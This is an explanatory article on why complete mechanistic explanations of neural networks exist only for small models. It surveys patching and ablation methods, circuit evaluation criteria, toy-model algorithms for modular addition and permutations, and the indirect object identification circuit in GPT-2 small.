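# Why complete end-to-end mechanisms remain confined to small language models

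## What counts as a complete mechanism and how one is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal workings turn its input into its output. Developers choose the network's design and training procedure, but training sets its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. Nobody knows in advance what method of solving a problem the network will learn. Researchers have had most of their success on small language models. In the best-known case, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, picks the right name to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For the large models that companies sell, researchers have partial accounts of single prompts or single abilities. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),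 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone can explain about it, and they warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

The apparent size of the gap depends on what counts as an explanation, and papers differ considerably on that.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every later component reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get a higher probability of being the next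 token.

Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that where a head looks is entirely separable from what it copies. At position i, a head adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W · xⱼ

to the residual stream. Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, W is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that the head gives to position j. The shares come from a different fixed matrix, which compares the vectors at the two positions. So a researcher can show convincingly that a head copies names and still have no idea why it looks at one name and not the other.

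MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) process information within one token position. An MLP passes the vector through a layer of simple units called neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries, and adds the result back to the stream. MLPs have been harder to explain than attention heads from the start. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models without MLPs because they had made so little headway with them, and called this a major weakness of their work. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 connections between the model's components.

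Heads and neurons are parts of the architecture, but researchers would like to describe models in terms of features. These are directions or units in the model's activations (the values its components produce on a given input) that stand for a recognisable property of the input or output, such as "this word is a name". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature. Features also don't match neurons one to one, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by having single neurons take part in many features. This works provided that only a few features are active at a time. The residual stream also has few dimensions relative to what it may have to carry. Elhage and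 colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. The rest of the methodology tests that claim.

### Patching and ablation

In an invented example, a model should complete the prompt "Mia has a cat. Mia's pet is a" with "cat". A second prompt is identical except that "dog" replaces "cat"; researchers call two such prompts a minimal pair. The logit difference, here the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog", measures the model's answer. One head, A, adds 3 to this difference on the cat prompt and subtracts 3 on the dog prompt, while the rest of the model adds 1 on both. The logit difference is therefore 4 on the cat prompt and −2 on the dog prompt.

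In activation patching, the researcher runs the cat prompt, saves A's activation, runs the dog prompt, and overwrites A's activation with the saved one. The logit difference rises from −2 to 4, so A accounts for the whole gap between the two prompts.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, and there are three common ways to do it on the cat prompt:

- Zero ablation sets A's output to 0, which leaves a logit difference of 1.
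- Mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of prompts. If two-thirds of them have cats, the average is +1 and the logit difference is 2.
- Resample ablation uses A's output on another prompt. That gives 4 if the other prompt has a cat and −2 if it has a dog, so again 2 on average.

Mean and resample ablation give the same result here only because the invented model is purely additive. In a real model, later layers respond non-linearly, and the average of a cat activation and a dog activation may be a state that no prompt produces. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts the average activation, from resample ablation, which averages the effects of many different swaps.

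The choice of ablation method can change which components count as part of the circuit. Zero is an arbitrary value, and Wang and colleagues note that later components may rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant. Mean ablation preserves whatever stays the same across the prompts, so if every prompt asks for a pet, it won't reveal the components that select an animal word. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) demonstrates the problem on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. That connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling, because positions are the same for every input. Defining a correct circuit therefore requires specifying the ablation method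 as well as the set of prompts. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared had used the same procedure.

Patching likewise misses the parts of a mechanism that handle whatever the two prompts share. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example from a coding task in which both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, though the name changed from pair to pair. Patching between the two prompts misses the components that copy the variable name, although the model could not do the task without them.

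The direction of the copying also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs that component. If the behaviour needs two components, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one visibly disrupts the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, corrupting only one has no effect, so an experimenter who only corrupts components one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

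### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit, and most later work starts from them. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference over the prompts. F(C) is that average after ablating everything outside the circuit.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. Many papers express faithfulness as a percentage. Hanna and colleagues use (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's score and b and b′ are the full model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. A circuit that scored 3.4 in the pet model would have a faithfulness of (3.4 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 90%.

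The pet model could also have a second head, B, that contributes nothing while A works and adds 2 when A is removed. Researchers call this self-repair, and it happens in real models; Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. Someone who has found only A and ablates B gets a logit difference of 4, the same as the full model's. Faithfulness is perfect, but the account is still wrong about the model, because setting A to zero lowers the logit difference to 3 in the full model and to 1 in the circuit.

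Completeness rules this out by requiring the circuit to include every component the model uses for the behaviour, including backups. Formally, F(C∖K) should be close to F(M∖K) for every subset K of the circuit, meaning that the circuit and the model should still behave alike when the same components are removed from both. With K = {A}, the gap in the pet model is 2, so the circuit fails. Nobody can test every subset of a sizeable circuit, since 26 heads already have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled subsets instead, and their circuit failed when they searched for the most damaging ones. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) calls completeness computationally intractable.

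Minimality requires that the circuit contain nothing the behaviour does not need. For each component v, there should be some set K of other circuit components such that removing v after K makes a large difference to the score. K is removed first because a backup component may matter only when the components it backs up are missing. Removing B from the circuit {A, B} changes nothing while A is present, but lowers the score from 3 to 1 once A is gone, so B meets the requirement.

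These definitions vary between papers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures minimality as the fraction of the model's connections that the circuit uses, and faithfulness by comparing whole probability distributions rather than two logits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality, because a circuit that fails when any one component is removed may still work when several are removed together. Readers therefore have to check which definition a paper uses when it calls a circuit "faithful" or "minimal".

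A circuit can also score well on average while matching the model badly on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found circuits like this, whose overshoots and undershoots cancelled out over the whole set of prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined prompts that models get wrong and found that published circuits often reproduce the wrong answers less well than the right ones.

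### Causal scrubbing

All three criteria test which components matter, but they barely test the researcher's explanation of what those components do. A researcher could wrongly claim that head A counts vowels without changing any of the scores above.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Lawrence Chan and others, 2022) sets out a way to test a hypothesis about how a model works. The researcher first draws the hypothesis as a diagram of simple computations and matches each one to a part of the model. For the pet model, the diagram might contain one computation, "which animal does the owner have?", matched to head A. Working backwards from the output, the procedure then replaces each activation with its value on another prompt, picked at random from those that are equivalent under the hypothesis. On a cat prompt, A's activation may come from any other prompt with a cat in it, however different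 the rest of that prompt is. Activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis may come from any prompt. All these swaps happen in the same run. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as before. Under the vowel-counting hypothesis, cat prompts would receive activations from dog prompts with the same number of vowels, and performance would collapse.

Explanations that had looked good did rather worse under this test. For a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, the looser versions of the hypothesis preserved 84% to 88% of performance, and the most specific version preserved 72%. For induction, in which a model continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, the simple account of a two-layer model preserved 35%, which rose to 86% after the researchers added several more pathways.

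Passing the test does not prove an explanation correct either. The test cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, and it can favour an explanation that leaves out components which push against the right answer. In later comments on the post, co-authors said they were unsure what a middling percentage means. They also said the method had been slow to catch on partly because it makes explanations look bad. Three years later, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still relied on mean ablation and left full causal scrubbing to future work.

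### Four levels of explanation and a working standard

A paper can explain a behaviour in one or more of four ways. It can name the parts involved, such as head A. It can describe what each part does, for example that head A attends to the animal word in the earlier sentence and copies it. It can state the algorithm, such as finding the sentence about the same owner and then outputting the animal. Or it can predict the output quantitatively, or prove something about it, for example that the logit difference on this prompt will be 4 and will shrink by a specified amount if Mia also has a dog.

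Most of the automation has gone into identifying the parts. Working out what they do remains largely manual, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). For stating the algorithm, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal theory of when an intelligible algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* finds circuits with mathematical guarantees. One can prove that a circuit matches its model on a whole range of inputs without knowing what its parts do, so the four are not successive stages.

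Call an account of a behaviour a complete mechanism if it meets four conditions:

1. It states the behaviour and the inputs it covers.
2. It explains every step from input tokens to output, including why the heads attend where they do and what the MLPs compute, and it survives intervention tests.
3. It predicts the model's failures as well as its successes.
4. It holds on inputs that played no part in finding it.

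This requires more than circuit completeness, which concerns only whether any parts are missing. The conditions come from several sources. Wang and colleagues list the attention patterns of one group of heads and the effect of the MLPs among the things they do not understand. Sharkey and colleagues treat explaining unusual failures as one way to validate a hypothesis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires an explanation to remain useful beyond the few examples on which researchers discovered it, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests its chosen heads on prompts that were not used to choose them.

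Researchers have not agreed on this combination of conditions. Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving and propose their own five-dimension evaluation framework. One can also object that the four conditions are too strict. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that a circuit that restores about 90% of performance may be a better target than one that restores all of it, because the last few points can require many more components, and a perfectly faithful circuit may be too big for anyone to understand. That is a fair point about what is worth doing. An account can fall well short of the conditions and still be useful, and many researchers whose work falls short were not trying to meet them.

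Small models have fewer than about one billion parameters; GPT-2 small has roughly 124 million. Mid-sized models have about one to one hundred billion. Production models are those that a major developer sells or serves to the public. We define this last class by use because developers often don't disclose parameter counts, and it isn't limited to the most capable models today. The production model that researchers have studied most closely is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They have studied it chiefly through attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced which others on one prompt.

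## Toy models whose algorithms have been worked out exactly

The explanations that come closest to meeting the four conditions are of networks much simpler than a language model. A researcher trains a small network on one mathematical task until it makes almost no mistakes, then tries to work out from its weights what method it learned.

### Addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the exact algorithm a transformer uses for addition modulo 113, where counting starts again from 0 at 113, so 50 + 70 makes 7. The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It reads two numbers and an equals sign and has to output their sum modulo 113.

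There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers trained the model on 30% of them. After about 1,400 passes through the data, the model had memorised these but still failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes, a delayed jump called grokking. By then the model couldn't simply be looking answers up, because it got sums right that weren't in its training data.

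The method it has learned starts by turning each number a into two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and adding 1 to a moves the point round by a fixed angle. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two inputs according to the school identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

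sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

which give the point for the sum. The wrap-around at 113 needs no extra work, because a full turn leads back to the same place. Finally, the model scores every candidate answer c by

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

A clock face gives a small example, with 12 in place of 113 and k = 1, so each step is 30°. To add 10 and 3, we place 10 at 300°, which is the point (0.5, −0.87), and 3 at 90°, which is (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, so the sum is 1. Candidate 1 scores 1, candidate 2 scores 0.87, and candidate 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

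The gap between 1 and 0.87 is small, and with 113 numbers on the circle it can be close to zero. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. To separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly, the model adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

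The identities require multiplication, and transformers have no dedicated component for it. But an attention head multiplies what it copies by its attention weight. In each of two heads in this model, the copied value and the attention weight are waves of the same frequency, so their product contains terms like cos(wa)·cos(wb). These two heads cover only frequencies 35 and 52, and the other two mainly amplify the inputs, so the MLP has to compute the remaining products.

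Nanda and colleagues tested the account by replacing or removing parts of the model and measuring the loss, the error score that training minimises.

| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
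| Remove from the MLP activations the ten directions that carry the five frequencies | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.7, so the model is useless without those ten directions. The weighted sum of cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits, and removing the other 5% improves the model's performance. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, learned the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

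This is much stronger evidence than ablation scores alone, because the formula specifies every logit on every input. Nanda and colleagues describe the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they had shown that the MLP produces the right waves, not how its neurons do so. The later paper explains that step as numerical integration, in which the neurons' outputs add up to an approximation of an integral. The step had gone unexplained for almost two years, even though this model is about as favourable a case as anyone could design.

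### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the method above the clock algorithm and trained networks on addition modulo 59 to see how often it appears. A standard one-layer transformer learned the clock algorithm. In another model, they fixed the attention so that it didn't vary with the input. This meant the attention couldn't multiply two inputs together, but the model still reached 100% accuracy.

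It did so by averaging the two points instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 3 on the clock face, the average of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at 15°, half of the 30° that stands for 1. Every pair of numbers that sums to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. The model therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, or which slice of the pizza it falls in. That takes absolute values, which are easy to compute with the model's ReLU neurons. Each one outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so two of them together can make an absolute value.

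The two algorithms predict different logits:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle. For 10 and 3 it is 0.26. For 10 and 4, which sit opposite each other, it is zero, because their midpoint is the centre of the pizza and doesn't identify a slice. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. Its accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle and 100% with all six.

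When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention model, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula explained 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock formula could easily have taken 75% as decent partial confirmation of it.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with a range of attention levels between fixed and normal, and found that the algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention approached normal. Wider networks needed more attention before the change occurred. Both algorithms rely on arranging the numbers in circles, but only 34% of the one-layer transformers did this, along with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the other networks may have been near misses. Some clearly weren't, because their numbers lay along a line or a looping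 three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those networks to future work.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. In each, a cluster of neurons responds to numbers at a roughly regular spacing, such as every fourth number, and several clusters with different spacings together single out one answer. This is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several others. This claim seems compatible with Zhong and colleagues' results, since the networks can share an algorithm at one level of description and differ in how their parts carry it out.

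### How networks combine permutations

Researchers disagreed more directly about a related task, combining permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120. Doing one permutation after another gives a third, which a network can learn to predict from the first two. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of operation a group. The numbers 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113.

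Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve all such tasks in the same way. Representation theory assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest when c is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock's scoring formula is a special case.

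The evidence resembled that for modular addition. In a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, two of these representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the neurons' component for ρ(ab), the combined matrix of the larger representation, raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task but came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that respond to cosets, which are families of permutations with something in common, such as all those that send 1 to 5. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. The neuron for the coset that sends 1 to 5 adds a number that depends on the first permutation to one that depends on the second, and the two cancel if and only if the combined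 permutation sends 1 to 5. If they don't cancel, the network can rule out every answer that sends 1 to 5. Twenty-five checks like this, one for each pairing of an object with a place, are enough to identify the combined permutation.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account as well as it fitted the matrix account. They also reported a result that the matrix account did not predict. A coset neuron only needs to register whether its two numbers cancel, and ReLU loses half of that information because it sets negative sums to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should therefore help, and it cut the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to less than 10⁻¹².

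Stander and colleagues' interventions didn't settle the matter. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on a model for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. They concluded that both earlier papers had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons work together.

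In their own account, the matrices shuffle a small set of learned vectors, and the network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of these vectors. This explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, a finding that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The common one needs 5 vectors and so 25 neurons, whereas the rarer one needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

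### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used a test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands a model should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying it on every input. A program takes the model's weights and the proposed explanation, and returns an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach. The program assumes the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, so a bad explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false.

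Gross and colleagues studied 151 small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no MLP. The head attends far more to larger numbers (each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4) and copies whatever it attends to.

Checking all 64⁴ (roughly 17 million) inputs takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%. Part of the explanation makes the proof much shorter. The order of the numbers barely affects the model's output, and the model provably gets a sequence right if it gets right all the simpler sequences made from the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Using these facts, the researchers proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 34 million operations.

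An even shorter proof also used the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. It took about 2 million operations, but the best guaranteed accuracy fell to 70.2%, and some variants guaranteed practically nothing. The models were as accurate as before, but the proof no longer accounted for behaviour that the simplified explanation didn't capture. Models that matched the simplification more closely got better guarantees from proofs of the same length.

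Wu and colleagues trained 100 permutation networks. Using the coset account, they could guarantee no accuracy above 0% for any of them. Using their own account, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. For roughly half of the networks, they could guarantee nothing with their own account either. On inspection, many of these did not fit the account, for instance because some of the required neurons were missing. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

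The 0% should not count as a refutation of the coset account. That informal explanation had to be translated into a program, and proponents of a rival explanation did this. They acknowledge that they may have made some of its assumptions more pessimistic than necessary.

A more general problem is noise, the small leftover parts of a model that follow no pattern anyone can describe. The errors it causes mostly cancel in practice. A hundred independent errors of size 1, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for how they interact has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues ran into this when they simplified each of the four matrices that determine where the model's attention head attends. The worst case they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect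 the problem gets worse as errors pass through more layers, which would make it harder to prove things about large models, but they did not measure this because all their models had one layer.

### Models with a known answer, and models without one

Researchers can also avoid having to decide which explanation of a model is right by building the model from a known algorithm. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. An interpretability method can then be tested on whether it recovers the original program from the compiled model. Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer was one such compiled model. Success on these models is only a minimum requirement for a method, because trained networks are much messier. *Tracr* lists lack of realism among the approach's limitations and says that nobody is likely to compile a full language model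 this way.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has published much smaller models that are harder to explain. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, while the modular addition model has more than 200,000. Part of the difference is that ARC sets a higher standard for an explanation. *AlgZoo* acknowledges the earlier work on modular addition and group operations, but holds that the field is not close to understanding its own models in ARC's sense. Still, the comparison suggests that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The modular addition model is understandable largely because it repeats one regular pattern throughout its weights.

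It also helps that mathematicians had already worked out the pattern. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) predicts that exact analysis will be hard for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because some of the operations have no known formula for researchers to look for. Stander and colleagues say they found the work difficult even though they had a small model, a well-studied task with one right answer to every question, and the ability to run the model on every possible input.

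Language models have almost none of these properties. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token prompts, compared with 17 million inputs for the model that finds the largest of four numbers. Most prompts have no single correct continuation. A language model also uses the same weights for many tasks, and a result may depend on steps spread over dozens of layers.

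Some of the mathematics carries over to larger models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues showing that 28 neurons in a single MLP layer carry out addition in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The model uses these neurons both for plain arithmetic and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. A complete mechanism for that question would also have to include how the model recognises that it calls for addition and how it gets from the sum to the word "February".

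## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification (IOI) is the best-known attempt to explain a language model's behaviour from input to output. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, rather than "John", its subject. The researchers made prompts like this by putting random names, places and objects into 15 sentence patterns. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

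### From the repeated name to the answer

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one left. According to Wang and colleagues, 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out a version of this procedure.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "and", after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
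| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Attend to "and" and signal a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Help to supply the answer if the name movers are removed |

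The circuit detects the repeated name in two ways. The duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first. The induction heads rely on the previous-token heads, which have already recorded at "and" that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", the induction heads use this record to attend to "and". In ordinary text this helps a model continue a phrase it has seen before, but here their output serves as a pointer to the first "John".

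At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. They use it to change the vector that the name movers compare with earlier positions, so the name movers attend less to "John". On average, the name movers give 59% of their attention to the right name, and they copy whatever they attend to into the output.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name itself ("avoid John") or its location ("avoid the name that came first"). To find out, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Reversing the name information cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the location took it to −0.99, and reversing both took it to −3.16, which put "John" ahead by almost as much as "Mary" had been. GPT-2 small therefore uses both signals but relies more on location.

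### Working backwards with path patching

Wang and colleagues found these heads by tracing influences back from the output towards the input. In ordinary activation patching, a change to one head spreads through every later component, so they developed a variant called path patching to measure only a head's direct influence.

To test one head, they run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". They then rerun the original prompt, replacing the chosen head's output with its output from the three-name prompt and keeping every other head's output unchanged. The change can reach the final logits only through the residual stream and the MLPs. If the logit difference falls, the head was directly raising the right name's logit relative to the other name's.

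Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching lowered the logit difference for three of them, which the researchers called name movers, and raised it for two others, which they called negative name movers. They then looked for earlier heads that affect where the name movers attend and found the S-inhibition heads. They repeated the procedure until they reached the heads that detect the repetition.

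To test what the name movers do, they also took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's copying matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign reversed, the negative name movers scored 98% on the same test. It is less clear why a model would learn heads that lower the right answer's score. The researchers speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

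### Backup name movers

When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss. The researchers selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". *ObserverBench* (2026) reproduced the backup effect by ablating whole groups of heads.

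Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different account of what happens. They treat an ablation as one setting of a dial, λ, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the ablated component's signal is gone and −1 when the signal is reversed. A later head's contribution to the answer is then roughly

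c + γλ

where c and γ are constants for that head. If γ is negative, the head pushes against the earlier signal, and it pushes less when the signal is weaker. Head B in the pet model would fit this with a contribution of 2 − 2λ. It adds nothing in the intact model and 2 when A is removed, but it would also add 1 if A ran at half strength. An experimenter who only switches A on and off can't tell this apart from a spare part that turns on in an emergency.

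Seven of the ten later IOI heads that their intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that removing the name movers releases an opposition already present in the intact model, and they report the same pattern in four mid-sized models. On this view, the backups respond to the name movers even in the intact model, so describing them as idle until needed is misleading.

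### The original validation

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts with three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. The often-quoted figure of 87% faithfulness comes from this 13% gap.

To test completeness, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model. The two behaved alike when the removed heads were a random set or one whole group. But the researchers also searched for damaging sets by adding one head at a time, and removing some of these sets left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of these sets consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because such sets include heads from several groups, they give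 little indication of what is missing from the circuit.

As evidence of minimality, the researchers showed that each head changes the score by at least 1% of the full logit difference once a suitable set of other heads is removed. This threshold is low, and two of the backup name movers meet it by changing the score only from 0.41 to 0.45.

The 87% figure looks less impressive next to a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which has no backup or negative name movers and a gap of only 0.1 from the full model. By faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit is better. The researchers preferred the larger one because removing random sets or whole groups of heads quickly shows that the smaller one is incomplete. Under the harder search, however, the two circuits did about equally badly.

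### Steps without an explanation

All of these tests left the model's 12 MLPs running, so the 87% result is for 26 heads plus every MLP. The researchers concentrated on attention heads because the task depends on moving information between words. But the MLPs do more than pass information along. Ablating all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. Ablating only the first had a similar effect, while ablating any other single MLP made little difference. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role in the task for future work.

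The account of the heads also has gaps. The researchers say they do not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do or how the induction heads' output comes to work as a pointer. They suspect the pointer encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the name, because lengthening the start of the prompt left the logit difference almost unchanged, but they did not work out the encoding. Some heads also match their labels only loosely. For example, one of the four induction heads gives less than 10% of its attention to the word it is supposed to attend to.

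The circuit also does not explain why GPT-2 small outputs a name at all. Every prompt calls for a name, so mean ablation preserves the information that one is needed.

### How far the score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness score depends on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using activations from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ignoring token positions. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%. Even with the original procedure, the score was higher for prompts that name the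 subject first, and it rose with the number of prompts in the average.

Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero on those prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched the original task's inputs for the worst cases and found prompts, some with romantic contexts, on which the circuit's output differed greatly from the model's.

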